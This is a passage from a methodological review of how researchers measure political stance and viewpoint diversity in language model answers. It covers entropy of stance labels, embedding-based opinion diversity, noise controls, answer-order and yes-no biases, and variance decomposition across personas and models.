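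Errors of this kind add spread even though they look harmless. Suppose a model's answers are all mostly in favour, but the classifier marks a fifth of them as only in favour. The labels then have an entropy of 0.72 instead of 0. Merging "only" and "mostly" removes this error, and it raised the classifier's score to 0.88. An evaluator measuring spread between sides should therefore merge these labels first.

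Röttger and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025. They counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral form had the same label. Every model had a default stance on at least 156 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues and took a side on 111 of those. It wrote against racism and domestic violence, as most people would want, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. It was nearly always neutral on the ethics of abortion. These stances held across 1,000 different writing tasks, so they are better evidence of a narrow default spread than getting the same answer to one repeated question.

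Combining several of these models would have added little variety. For every pair of models, the label distributions differed by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The clearest differences were on Chinese politics, where the two Chinese model families, Qwen and DeepSeek, were less critical than the others.

The positive and negative prompts show how far an instruction can move a model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini consistently took the requested side on 167 issues when asked to write in favour and on 197 when asked to write against. Strong defaults were harder to overcome. The more often the models' answers to neutral prompts on an issue were only in favour, the less often their answers to negative prompts were only against (a correlation of −0.58).

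Prompt-following alone would not produce this pattern, because a model that only followed its prompt would do so equally well on every issue. However, 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideology, where models have strong default positions and safety training discourages them from arguing the other side. The correlation may therefore be weaker on ordinary political disputes.

### Newer models and Swedish politics

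Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer models in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's election in September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from Swedish voting-advice questionnaires and added ten of their own. They put each proposal, in all three forms, into 77 of the IssueBench templates, translated into Swedish, for a total of 148,302 prompts across six models.

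The models followed instructions closely. Depending on the model, 83% to 93% of the texts took the requested side when the prompt asked for support, and 97% to 99% did when it asked for opposition. Parties still disagree about most of these proposals, so resistance was less likely than with racism or domestic violence.

When the prompt didn't request a side, the models differed much more. OpenAI's GPT Chat Latest wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues, whereas Grok 4.3 did so on 9. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50 issues. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

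The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this support. The paper's example of a neutral prompt, "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already asks for one side. The results on gender also suggest this, because the models supported proposals from opposite political camps. On a scale from −2 (only against) to +2 (only in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the lack of opposition may come from how the proposals are worded.

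On the same two proposals, Grok's texts opposed the progressive change (a score of −0.46) and supported the conservative one (+1.92). Wording cannot explain these scores, because a model that only follows the wording will support both proposals. Comparing two proposals that point in opposite political directions is therefore a useful check.

*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, draws on a comparison of the models' average scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parties. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue and so be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The models' actual average distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. A model may therefore appear in the middle only because it avoided taking sides, or because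 its texts for and against cancelled out.

All of these results depend on labels from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for two people to label independently as a check, but had not completed it when they released the paper. About 7% of DeepSeek's texts were also missing because the model returned blank answers.

### The entropy of stance labels

An average score hides how varied the texts behind it are. Entropy, which Lake and colleagues computed for repeated yes-or-no answers, measures that variety for any set of labels. The 77 texts that Grok wrote about a third legal gender make a good example:

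| Label | Texts | Share without refusals | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in favour | 11 | 0.149 | 0.41 |
| Mostly in favour | 1 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| Neutral or ambivalent | 25 | 0.338 | 0.53 |
| Mostly against | 17 | 0.230 | 0.49 |
| Only against | 20 | 0.270 | 0.51 |
| Refusal | 3 | – | – |

The last column sums to an entropy of 2.02. The maximum with five labels is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, so the texts are spread widely. Only 17 of the texts were mostly against the proposal, although the average of −0.46 suggests mild opposition. Twenty were entirely against it, and 11 were entirely in favour. With the "only" and "mostly" labels merged, the entropy is 1.45 out of a possible 1.58.

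Grok wrote one text for each template at a temperature of 0, so the entropy measures how much its stance depended on the writing task. It does not show whether Grok would change sides if given the same task twice. To separate the two, an evaluator has to repeat each prompt and compute the entropy within prompts as well as across them.

Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the labels are. It is 1 if half of a model's texts are only in favour and the other half mostly in favour, and it is also 1 if half are only in favour and half only against. The variance of the scores is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second, so both entropy and variance are worth reporting.

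Small samples tend to underestimate entropy. A model that is equally likely to argue for and against has a true entropy of 1, but five answers from it give 0.83 on average, and twenty give about 0.96, so two models' entropies are comparable only if they come from the same number of answers. With five answers and four labels, as in Lake and colleagues' study, the entropy can also take only six values, which is too coarse to be very informative about a single question.

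### Extracting the opinions

A stance label leaves out the reasons for the stance. Two essays against a wealth tax get the same label even if one argues that rich people will leave the country and the other that the tax is unfair to savers. Yao's study, which found that one-sentence personas increased the diversity of opinions, used a method that captures such differences.

Yao took 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and, in the basic set-up, collected 20 answers to each. A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, then split every answer into separate opinions that someone could agree or disagree with. It left out facts, practical tips and empty hedges such as "It's complex". Yao checked 398 of the extractions by hand and judged 98% of them correct.

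An embedding model then converted each opinion into a vector, a list of 1,536 numbers. Opinions with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If x₁ to x_N are the vectors, each scaled to length 1, three measures describe their diversity:

- Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between two opinions: MPD = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (1 − xᵢ·xⱼ).
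- Cluster count is the number of groups left after merging similar opinions. Yao stopped merging when the average similarity between groups fell below 0.65.
- The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different opinions: VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ). Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of all pairwise similarities, divided by N. The score is 1 if all the opinions are identical and N if they are all unrelated.

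Suppose that a model's answers yield ten opinions, each of them one of two unrelated claims:

| How the ten opinions divide | Mean pairwise distance | Cluster count | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.56 | 2 | 2 |

The cluster count treats a claim that appears once the same as one that appears five times, so it suits questions about which claims a model ever produces. The other two measures depend on how common each claim is, so they better describe what a typical user would read.

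Cluster counts and Vendi scores tend to rise with the number of opinions, which makes long answers look more diverse. Rarefaction, a method from ecology, corrects for this by drawing random samples of equal size from each set of opinions and averaging the results. Yao drew 30 samples each time. The correction can reverse a result. DeepSeek gave more opinions without a persona, and those answers contained 114 clusters per question on average, compared with 107 when each answer came from a persona with a different occupation. After rarefaction, the counts were 60 without personas and 80 with them.

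### What increases the diversity of opinions

A persona that gave only an occupation accounted for most of the gain. On DeepSeek, it raised the mean pairwise distance from 0.60 to 0.67, and a persona with a full biography raised it to 0.70. On all seven models, the occupation alone produced at least half of the biography's increase. Adding a name, age, race, gender and home town to the occupation lowered the distance on three models.

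Adding the instruction "Please consider diverse perspectives when responding" or raising the temperature changed the distance very little. The best of the simple alternatives was to give the model one of five personality descriptions, such as "analytical" or "warm", but this produced only about 40% of the gain from giving it an occupation.

Asking for diverse perspectives had only a weak effect, but it may still have changed individual answers. Yao pooled the opinions from all 20 answers before measuring them. Without a persona, an answer already contained about 17 opinions. If the request made each answer cover more of the same familiar points, the pool would hardly change. To know what a single user would read, an evaluator also has to measure the diversity within each answer.

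Follow-up questions worked better. When the user followed up twice with "What else do you think about this topic?", the distance rose on all six models Yao tested this way, even without a persona. A single answer therefore understates the range of points a model will raise.

Two conditions can be equally diverse and still produce different opinions. To measure this difference, Yao subtracted the average diversity of two conditions, A and B, from the diversity of their combined opinions:

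β-VS = VS(A ∪ B) − w_A · VS(A) − w_B · VS(B)

The weights w_A and w_B are the shares of opinions that come from conditions A and B. If the shares are equal and A produces only one claim while B produces only an unrelated one, each condition has a Vendi score of 1 and the combined set has a score of 2, so the difference is 1. If both produce only the same claim, the difference is 0.

A simpler measure is the share of clusters in one condition that have no close match in the other. Yao compared interviews, in which one persona answers three times in a row, with group discussions among five personas. On average, 79% of the clusters had no close match. Chance explains part of this figure, since 29% had no close match even when Yao randomly split the answers from a single condition in half.

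Yao concludes that about half of the clusters were unique to each format. This may be too high, because the 29% comes from single answers without a persona, which vary less in opinion than interview or discussion answers. Splitting the interview answers and the discussion answers each in half would give a fairer comparison.

### What embedding distance mistakes for disagreement

An embedding mostly reflects what a sentence is about. "The city should cap rents" and "The city should not cap rents" express opposite stances, but they share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors usually lie close together. The vector for "The city should build more homes" usually lies further from both, although one person could support both a rent cap and more building.

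This weakness affects the result for occupations. If a teacher persona mentions classrooms and a nurse persona mentions hospitals, the distance between their answers can increase even if they agree. Yao acknowledges that the measures could also give higher scores to implausible or off-topic opinions. Two other embedding models ranked the conditions similarly, but they may well have the same weakness.

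The human check is inconclusive. In each of 42 pairs, annotators compared an answer from a persona with only an occupation to one from a persona with demographic details. They judged the occupation answer broader in 38% of pairs and the demographic answer broader in 29%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did not compare either kind of answer with those from a model without a persona, although that comparison had produced the largest gain.

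An evaluator can combine the two methods to find out whether personas produce disagreement. The evaluator would extract the opinions, then use a classifier to label each one as for or against a specific proposal. The entropy of those labels would measure how evenly the opinions divide.

### Several views inside one answer

Most users read a single answer, so the spread of viewpoints within it matters more to them than the spread across twenty answers. The "neutral or ambivalent" label doesn't measure the spread within an answer, because it covers both answers that argue two sides in detail and answers that make no argument.

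Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, who found six viewpoints in their gun-control example, measured this spread using responses from 1,208 Americans. Each participant received three of 60 questions and wrote a short opinion on each. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on opinions others had written. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average.

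The models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score about 17%, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and the models represented a little over two of them. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it, the score was still only 69%.

The models also missed many common views. With each viewpoint weighted by the number of people who held it, an answer that satisfied only the largest group would score 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. A high average rating is hard to reach in a large group because people who share an opinion may still disagree about whether an answer represents it.

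About 60 participants answered each question, so the score for a viewpoint held by 5% of them depends on the ratings of about three people. The list of viewpoints is specific to the United States, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. To make later tests cheaper, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings. The ranking of models based on its predictions correlated strongly with the ranking based on human ratings (0.88).

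Covering many views is different from appearing neutral. On 15 questions also used in an earlier study of political slant, the models that covered more viewpoints tended to be those that people had judged more slanted. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and based on only seven models, so it is weak evidence of a real trade-off. Still, it suggests that a neutrality score cannot replace a measure of coverage.

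### Thirty words per answer

A newspaper test from June 2026 used a simpler measure. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models more than two dozen political questions for the Washington Post. The prompt limited each answer to 30 words. Schaul then marked by hand whether an answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table combines the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* with the shares in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*:

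| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The sixth model, Grok 4.3, gave more right-leaning answers than any other, but 40% of its answers were still exclusively left-leaning. Schaul also asked every question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable. A language model sorted these repeated answers and agreed with the reporter's judgement in 98% of cases.

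The result for GPT-5.5 looks very different from that of the Swedish study, in which another recent OpenAI model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 issues. The models, languages and questions all differed, and the word limit is also a likely cause. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space to add context, and OpenAI told the newspaper that it could not reproduce the findings.

Gemini's answers show that 30 words are enough to mention two sides, but the limit forces a model to choose between making one argument properly and mentioning two briefly. The test measures that choice, so it is poor evidence of what the same models would include in an answer of normal length. The scoring is also lenient about balance, because an answer with one argument from each side counts as "both" even if it covers only two of the six or so viewpoints that people hold.

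### Why one kind of spread can replace another

Lake and colleagues' 2024 study of Llama 2 found that post-training made repeated answers more alike, while more of them presented both sides. An evaluator would have reported a loss of diversity from measuring only the first change, or a gain from measuring only the second.

Lake and colleagues also produced part of this change without post-training, by giving the original model a few examples of well-written answers before asking the same questions. Its stances became more consistent, and its average answer grew from 37 words to 203. Word overlap between repeated answers rose from 0.17 to 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the post-trained model. Part of the lower spread therefore comes from writing in the style of an assistant rather than from losing views that the model expressed before.

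### Topics that never come up

Stance labels describe how a model treats the issues on the evaluator's list, but they don't show which subjects the model leaves out when a user asks an open question, such as how to deal with climate change.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) counted these omissions. They compared eight families of open models before and after post-training, using 64 versions of a request to describe the best or most promising response to climate change in one sentence. Each model answered every version 50 times. A language model extracted keywords from the answers, and the researchers sorted them into 48 topics. In a manual check, 89% of the assignments were correct. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how post-training changed the odds of each topic, allowing for differences between model families and prompts.

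After post-training, answers proposed renewable energy much more often, and proposed social and political change or alternative economic systems less often. On poverty and homelessness, they similarly proposed universal basic income and retraining more often, and reforms of renting and pensions less often. A set of answers can thus favour the same few solutions without arguing against the others.

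The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for the small original models. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the original answers mentioned renewable energy, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 83%, or roughly eight times as many answers.

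Nuclear energy became rarer after post-training in the open models, but four newer models from leading developers, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, mentioned it much more often. Asking these four to brainstorm before answering brought back some of the missing topics, although alternative economic systems remained rare. A model trained specifically on climate questions stayed closer to the original models' range.

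Asking for the single best solution in one sentence leaves little room for unusual ideas, so a missing topic might well appear if a user asked for ten solutions. An answer can also mention a topic such as nuclear energy in order to reject it, so a mention alone doesn't establish the answer's stance. An evaluator can address both problems by also asking for longer answers and labelling the stance each answer takes on the topics it mentions.

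## How much of the spread comes from noise, wording, instructions and the model

A model's answers can differ between two personas even if neither persona affects them. Chance, the wording of the question and the order of the answer options all add to the spread. Evaluators estimate each effect by changing one thing at a time, then compare it with the effect of the persona.

### Repeating the same question

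The simplest control is to repeat an identical prompt. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had 26 models take the Political Compass Test ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The spread between runs, measured as the combined standard deviation on the two axes, varied widely by model. It was 0.07 points for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.02 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on axes that run from −10 to +10. A noise floor measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another's. The noise can also be large enough to matter, since the seven models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested with 200,000 personas had dispersions between 0.76 and 1.57.

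Repeated runs used to measure noise have to keep the persona fixed. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) estimated the noise in a simulated population in two ways. Comparing answers across 120 different personas gave a standard deviation of about 1.4, but this included real differences between the personas. Asking three fixed personas the same thing 20 times each gave about 0.77. An evaluator who used the first figure would mistake effects well above chance for noise.

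Studies should also report noise in the units of the scale, because even a small amount of noise can be a large share of the variance when answers barely vary. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) ran the same personas through GPT-5 mini three times. On a question about political interest, differences between runs made up 35.5% of the variance, more than on any other question, yet 88% of the personas gave the same answer all three times. The share was high because the model answered "quite interested" for nearly every persona, so its answers had only 13% as much variance as people's answers.

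Distances have a noise floor of their own because they can't be negative. Two conditions with the same true position will still have slightly different averages, and any difference counts as displacement. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ on both axes and each condition has n runs, the expected distance between the two averages is

σ√(π/n)

assuming that the errors are normally distributed and independent. With σ = 1 and ten runs per condition, this is 0.56 points. A measured displacement of half a point would then be no evidence that a persona had done anything.

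*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as survey respondents, judged effects against the average difference between unchanged repeats of the survey, which was about 0.09 standard deviations. It also varied how much six models reasoned before answering. Only GPT-5.4's answers clearly shifted by more than 0.09, though Claude Opus 4.7's did so weakly.

Free text needs a similar baseline, since two long answers always differ somewhere. *Poli-Bias* (2026) scores how differently a model writes about the two sides of an international conflict. The researchers also scored 653 pairs of answers to prompts that differed only in ways that should not matter, and concluded that most of the absolute bias score reflected general differences between any two answers. Yao randomly split the answers from one condition for a similar purpose.

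The judge also adds noise. When *Poli-Bias* swapped the order of the two answers in a pair, Claude gave the pair the same total score only 44% of the time, so the paper averaged the scores from both orders.

### What lowering the temperature does

Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers more alike, but it can also change the average answer and make it more sensitive to wording. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 agrees with a statement 55% of the time and disagrees 45%. If "agree" scores +1 and "disagree" −1, its average is +0.10. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the same model agrees 88% of the time, for an average of +0.76.

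Now suppose that a slight rewording reverses the original probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the average falls from +0.10 to −0.10. At 0.1, it falls from +0.76 to −0.76, so the effect of the same rewording appears more than seven times as large.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* found this trade-off in real models. It splits the variance of a model's position C across prompts s into two parts:

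Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first part is the average variance of the answers to a single prompt. The second is the variance between the average positions that different prompts produce. Lowering the temperature shrank the first part and increased the second, so the total stayed roughly the same in the larger models. The shift was much stronger in the Qwen models than in the Gemma models. A model that looks stable at temperature 0 may therefore still change its position when the prompt is reworded.

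Low temperatures can also make a model worse at simulating people's survey answers. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), lowering the temperature made the average answers less accurate with every prompting method.

### Answer order

Repeating a prompt does not reveal the effect of answer order, because every repeat has the same order. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model chose one statement from each of a series of pairs of political statements. It picked the same statement in 98.6% of 493 repeated requests, but reversing the order of the two statements changed its choice in about 9% of pairs, about six times as often as repeating the request did. The direction of the order bias also differed between two sets of questions, so a single correction would not have removed it.

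A common remedy is to reverse the order for half of the samples. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this after finding that reversal moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. This removes the bias from the average but not from the spread. If the averages of the two halves differ by 0.20, the combined answers have a standard deviation of 0.10 even when all the answers within each half are identical. An evaluator measuring spread should average the two orders for each question and persona before computing the spread.

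*Navigating the digital spectrum* used four versions of each question: the standard one, one with the answers reversed, one with their letter labels reversed, and one with both reversed. A model that always picked the first answer would score 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis on the standard version, but averaging all four versions would put it at the centre.

The answers to some questions have no natural order. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) set two reasonable stances against each other on issues such as whether to keep nuclear power. Its five-point scale runs from one stance to the other, so a model cannot support both. If a model's support moves to the other stance when the two swap places, it has not expressed a stance on the issue, and counting both answers would make its views look more diverse than they are. Nikolaev found that models of all sizes rarely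 declared themselves neutral but were often incoherent.

### The pull of "yes" and "no"

The words of the answers can also attract a model, whatever order they appear in. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated this effect from the stance by asking about the same action in two ways, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?". Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when support requires a "yes", and p₋ the probability when support requires a "no". Then

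z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

where z estimates the stance and b the pull of the word. For example, if p₊ is 0.5 and p₋ is 0.9, then z is 0.4 and b is −0.4. The model supports the action, but it also tends to say "no". An evaluator who asked only whether it approved would have seen an even split.

Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, in 1.35 million trials. Every configuration had at least one bias, such as a pull towards a particular word or answer position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Of that, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 a pull towards whichever answer came last.

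GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test (−0.08). But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model strongly preferred the label for approving when the question asked about approving, and the label for opposing when it asked about opposing (+0.42). Reversing the order of the answers cannot reveal this preference. The test used moral dilemmas rather than party politics, but political questionnaires also ask models to accept or reject statements.

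Open answers are one way to avoid the problem. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, and another model classified them. The resulting stances correlated strongly with those from rating scales (median 0.87).

### Paraphrases and neutral personas

To measure the effect of wording, Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven models ten versions of the instruction, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". Each model's score on the economic axis had a standard deviation of only 0.12 to 0.40 points across the ten versions.

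Each version was run only once, so these figures include random variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash also took the test ten times with an identical prompt, and its results varied more across those runs (0.72) than across the ten wordings (0.23), so the wordings added no detectable spread. However, its average economic position was −5.32 in the identical runs, which had no such opening line, and −6.31 in the test of wordings. Adding an opening line may have shifted the position more than the choice of line did, although a change to the model between the two tests would also explain the gap.

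Bigger changes in wording have bigger effects, so a paraphrase test that makes only small changes can understate how much a model's position depends on wording. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, changing the language of the questionnaire often shifted a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. An instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved models 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end when they wrote an answer before choosing an option.

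A persona differs from the baseline in more than its politics, because it makes the prompt longer and gives the model a role. A neutral persona of the same length shows how much of the movement comes from these two changes. The main controls remove different things:

| Control | What it removes | What can still affect the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the prompt | Random variation, once averaged | Wording, answer order and persona |
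| Lowering the temperature | Variation between repeats | Wording, often more strongly |
| Reversing the answers | Preference for a position | Preference for a word such as "no" |
| Paraphrasing | Dependence on one wording | Anything the paraphrases share |
| Neutral persona of equal length | Effects of length and of having a role | The content and style of the political persona |

### Seven models and twelve personas

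Bućan and colleagues compared the effects of the persona and the model. They wrote 12 personas, covering four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three strengths each, from moderate to radical. A baseline was the thirteenth condition. The personas shared a template and addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe".

Seven models from different companies then answered the 70 statements of the 8values questionnaire ten times in each condition:

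7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 responses

Bućan and colleagues collected the answers over two days in May 2026 and set the temperature to 0.7. That setting may not have affected GPT-5, since *Plausible but Not Valid* lists the GPT-5 family among the models that ran at their default temperature whatever the researchers requested. The analysis focuses on two of the four 8values scores, economy and society, each scored from 0 to 100.

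### How variance decomposition works

Variance decomposition divides the spread of a set of scores among the factors that an experiment varied. It starts with the sum of squares, the total of the squared distances between the scores and their overall average. The share of a factor is

η² = SS_factor / SS_total

Suppose model A scores 20, 50 and 80 under three personas, and model B scores 26, 56 and 86. The overall average is 53. The persona averages are 23, 53 and 83, each over two scores, so the sum of squares for the persona is 2 × (30² + 0² + 30²) = 3,600. The model averages are 50 and 56, each over three scores, so the sum of squares for the model is 3 × (3² + 3²) = 54. The total sum of squares is 3,654, so the persona explains 98.5% of the variance and the model 1.5%.

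The result changes completely with milder instructions, even though the models themselves stay the same:

| Conditions | Model A | Model B | Share of the condition | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme personas | 20, 50, 80 | 26, 56, 86 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Mild personas | 47, 50, 53 | 53, 56, 59 | 40% | 60% |
| Paraphrases | 49, 50, 51 | 55, 56, 57 | 7% | 93% |

Model B scores 6 points higher than model A in every condition. The model's share of the spread rises from 1.5% to 93% only because the conditions differ less from one another. The share therefore depends on the chosen conditions as much as on the models.

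In real data, the gap between two models usually changes from one persona to another. This part of the variance is the interaction between persona and model. Repeated runs also differ by chance, which leaves a remainder. Bućan and colleagues' results were:

| Score | Persona | Model | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

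The interaction between model and persona accounted for three to seven times as much of the spread as the model alone. The models therefore differed more in how they responded to particular personas than in their average scores. The remainder was small, so chance contributed little to the spread of these scores. Individual answers may still have changed often, but random changes largely cancel out when many answers are combined into one score.

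### Why two studies reached opposite results

Sakhawat and colleagues decomposed the variance and found the opposite. On the economic score of the same questionnaire, the model explained 98.1% of the variance and the wording of the instruction only 0.4%. The model's share was above 90% on all five scores in their main results. The longer list in their appendix has one exception, an authority score from another questionnaire, where the model's share was 73%.

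Grok 4.1 Fast contributed a lot to the differences between models. It averaged +3.0 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, while the other six models averaged between −6.3 and −2.5. But the reported averages and standard deviations imply that, without Grok, differences between models would still account for about 96% of the variance.

The two studies are compatible because a model can hold nearly the same position under every paraphrase of an instruction and still move far from it under a persona. Sakhawat and colleagues used ten nearly identical instructions and no political personas, as in the last row of the example. Bućan and colleagues used personas that reached radical extremes, as in the first row, and they also attribute the disagreement to this difference.

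*Navigating the digital spectrum* measured the effects of both personas and prompt variations in a single experiment. Gemma 3 12B's economic position was −2.73 at baseline, +6.94 under a laissez-faire persona and −7.42 under a Marxist one. Within an extreme persona, the standard deviation across hundreds of combinations of language, wording and format was as low as about 0.5 points. These effects can be compared directly in points, whereas each one's share of the total spread would depend on what else the experiment varied.

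### Whether the low model share was guaranteed

Bućan and colleagues accept that the persona's large share of the spread is partly a product of their design, but they argue that the model's small share is not. They reason that a model with rigid guardrails would have barely changed its answers, which would have made the model's share substantial.

The argument is only partly right, because a rigid model doesn't necessarily increase the share of the spread explained by the choice of model. Suppose model A again scores 20, 50 and 80, while model B scores 50 under every persona. Both models average 50, so the choice of model explains 0% of the spread, and the persona and the interaction explain 50% each. If model B scored 70 under every persona instead, the choice of model would explain 25% and the interaction 37.5%.

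In both cases, the rigidity shows up in the interaction. The small interaction, only 5% to 8% of the spread, and the distance each model moved are therefore the better evidence against a rigid model. Both results could have come out differently, so the design did test the models' flexibility. The model's small share of the spread is weaker evidence because it depends heavily on how extreme the personas were.

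### Differences between the seven models

Bućan and colleagues measured dispersion from each model's baseline, not from the centre of its positions. Rounded to one decimal place, the scores were:

| Model | Dispersion |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24.0 |

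The 95% intervals of neighbouring models overlap substantially, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Bućan and colleagues therefore divide the models into a top three and a bottom four, and report a difference between the groups (p = 0.029). This test adds no information because they chose the groups after ranking the models, so every model in the first group had to score higher than every model in the second. There are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, and the test would have given a p-value of 1/35, or 0.029, whatever the scores were. They do describe the test as post hoc and do not treat it as confirmation.

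The overlapping intervals do not prove that the models are alike either. Bućan and colleagues computed them by resampling the 12 personas, and much of the intervals' width comes from radical personas moving a model further than moderate ones do. Comparing two models persona by persona would remove this source of variation, because all the models received the same personas. Kimi and Qwen moved furthest on all four 8values scores, which is some sign of a stable difference between them and the other models.

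### Length and temperature controls

The radical personas tended to be slightly longer than the moderate ones, so Bućan and colleagues tested whether length mattered by writing a 228-word persona without ideological content, the "Reflective Inquirer". It moved DeepSeek V3.1 by 3.94 points, compared with an average of 37.78 points for the four most extreme political personas.

Some of the 3.94 points may be noise. DeepSeek's economic score had a standard deviation of 4.7 between runs under the hardline authoritarian persona. If the noise was similar on both scores and in both conditions, the means of ten runs in each condition would be about 2.6 points apart on average even with no real effect. Length and having a role therefore account for at most about a tenth of DeepSeek's movement. Bućan and colleagues did not repeat the check on the other six models, all of which moved more than DeepSeek.

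They also tested temperature on DeepSeek. Under the hardline authoritarian persona, DeepSeek moved 45.8 points at a temperature of 0.7 and 41.2 points at 0.1. The 0.1 figure comes from only two runs, but a difference of this size would not change the conclusion.

Each persona had only one wording, so the 88% and 93% include the effect of that wording as well as of the persona's political content. Testing several wordings of each persona would separate the two.

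### When a neutral model starts to take sides

The 8values questionnaire scores a neutral answer as 0, halfway between agreement and disagreement, so a model that answers "neutral" to most statements has a baseline near the centre. If a persona makes it agree or disagree instead, its position moves, even though it has not given up any stance.

Suppose two models respond to ten statements, and each answer is scored +1 if it is left-wing, 0 if neutral and −1 if right-wing. At baseline, the first model gives two left-wing and eight neutral answers, while the second gives six left-wing and four right-wing answers, so both average +0.2. Under a left-wing persona, both give ten left-wing answers and average +1. Both averages rise by 0.8, but only the second model reversed its stance on any statements, and it did so on four.

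The problem is much worse for some of the seven models than for others. At baseline, Qwen3.6 Max Preview answered "neutral" 81.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite only 6.4%. The average fell from about 38% at baseline to 1.9% under the radical left-wing persona, so much of the measured movement must come from models starting to take sides. Bruinsma and colleagues found, using Swedish policy proposals, that models differ in the same way when they write freely.

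For each statement, an evaluator can record whether the model switched sides, moved from neutral to one side, or went from a weak answer to a strong one, and then count each kind of change. Only a switch of sides shows that the model can argue against its default stance. Bućan and colleagues released all the raw answers, so others could make this count for their seven models.

Software can also create neutral answers by mistake. Bućan and colleagues' original program recorded an answer as neutral whenever it could not read it. They corrected this by treating unreadable answers as missing, which changed the main averages by at most 0.124 points. The error would matter more in a study with many refusals or badly formatted answers.

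### Why the shares do not reveal the cause

The decomposition shows that most of the spread in Bućan and colleagues' experiment came from the personas and very little from chance, but it doesn't show why the personas changed the models' answers. One model might work out what an authoritarian would think about each statement, while another only checks whether the statement resembles the text of the persona. If both chose the same answers, their scores and every share in the decomposition would be identical.

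If much of the spread comes from the model, the cause is just as ambiguous. The models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested may have kept their positions because they had settled stances, or because none of the ten instructions gave them a reason to change. An experiment can separate these explanations only if they predict different answers. Bućan and colleagues look for such a difference in how models respond as a persona becomes more extreme, since a model that simply follows the prompt should keep changing its position.

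## Testing whether the model adapts to the person asking

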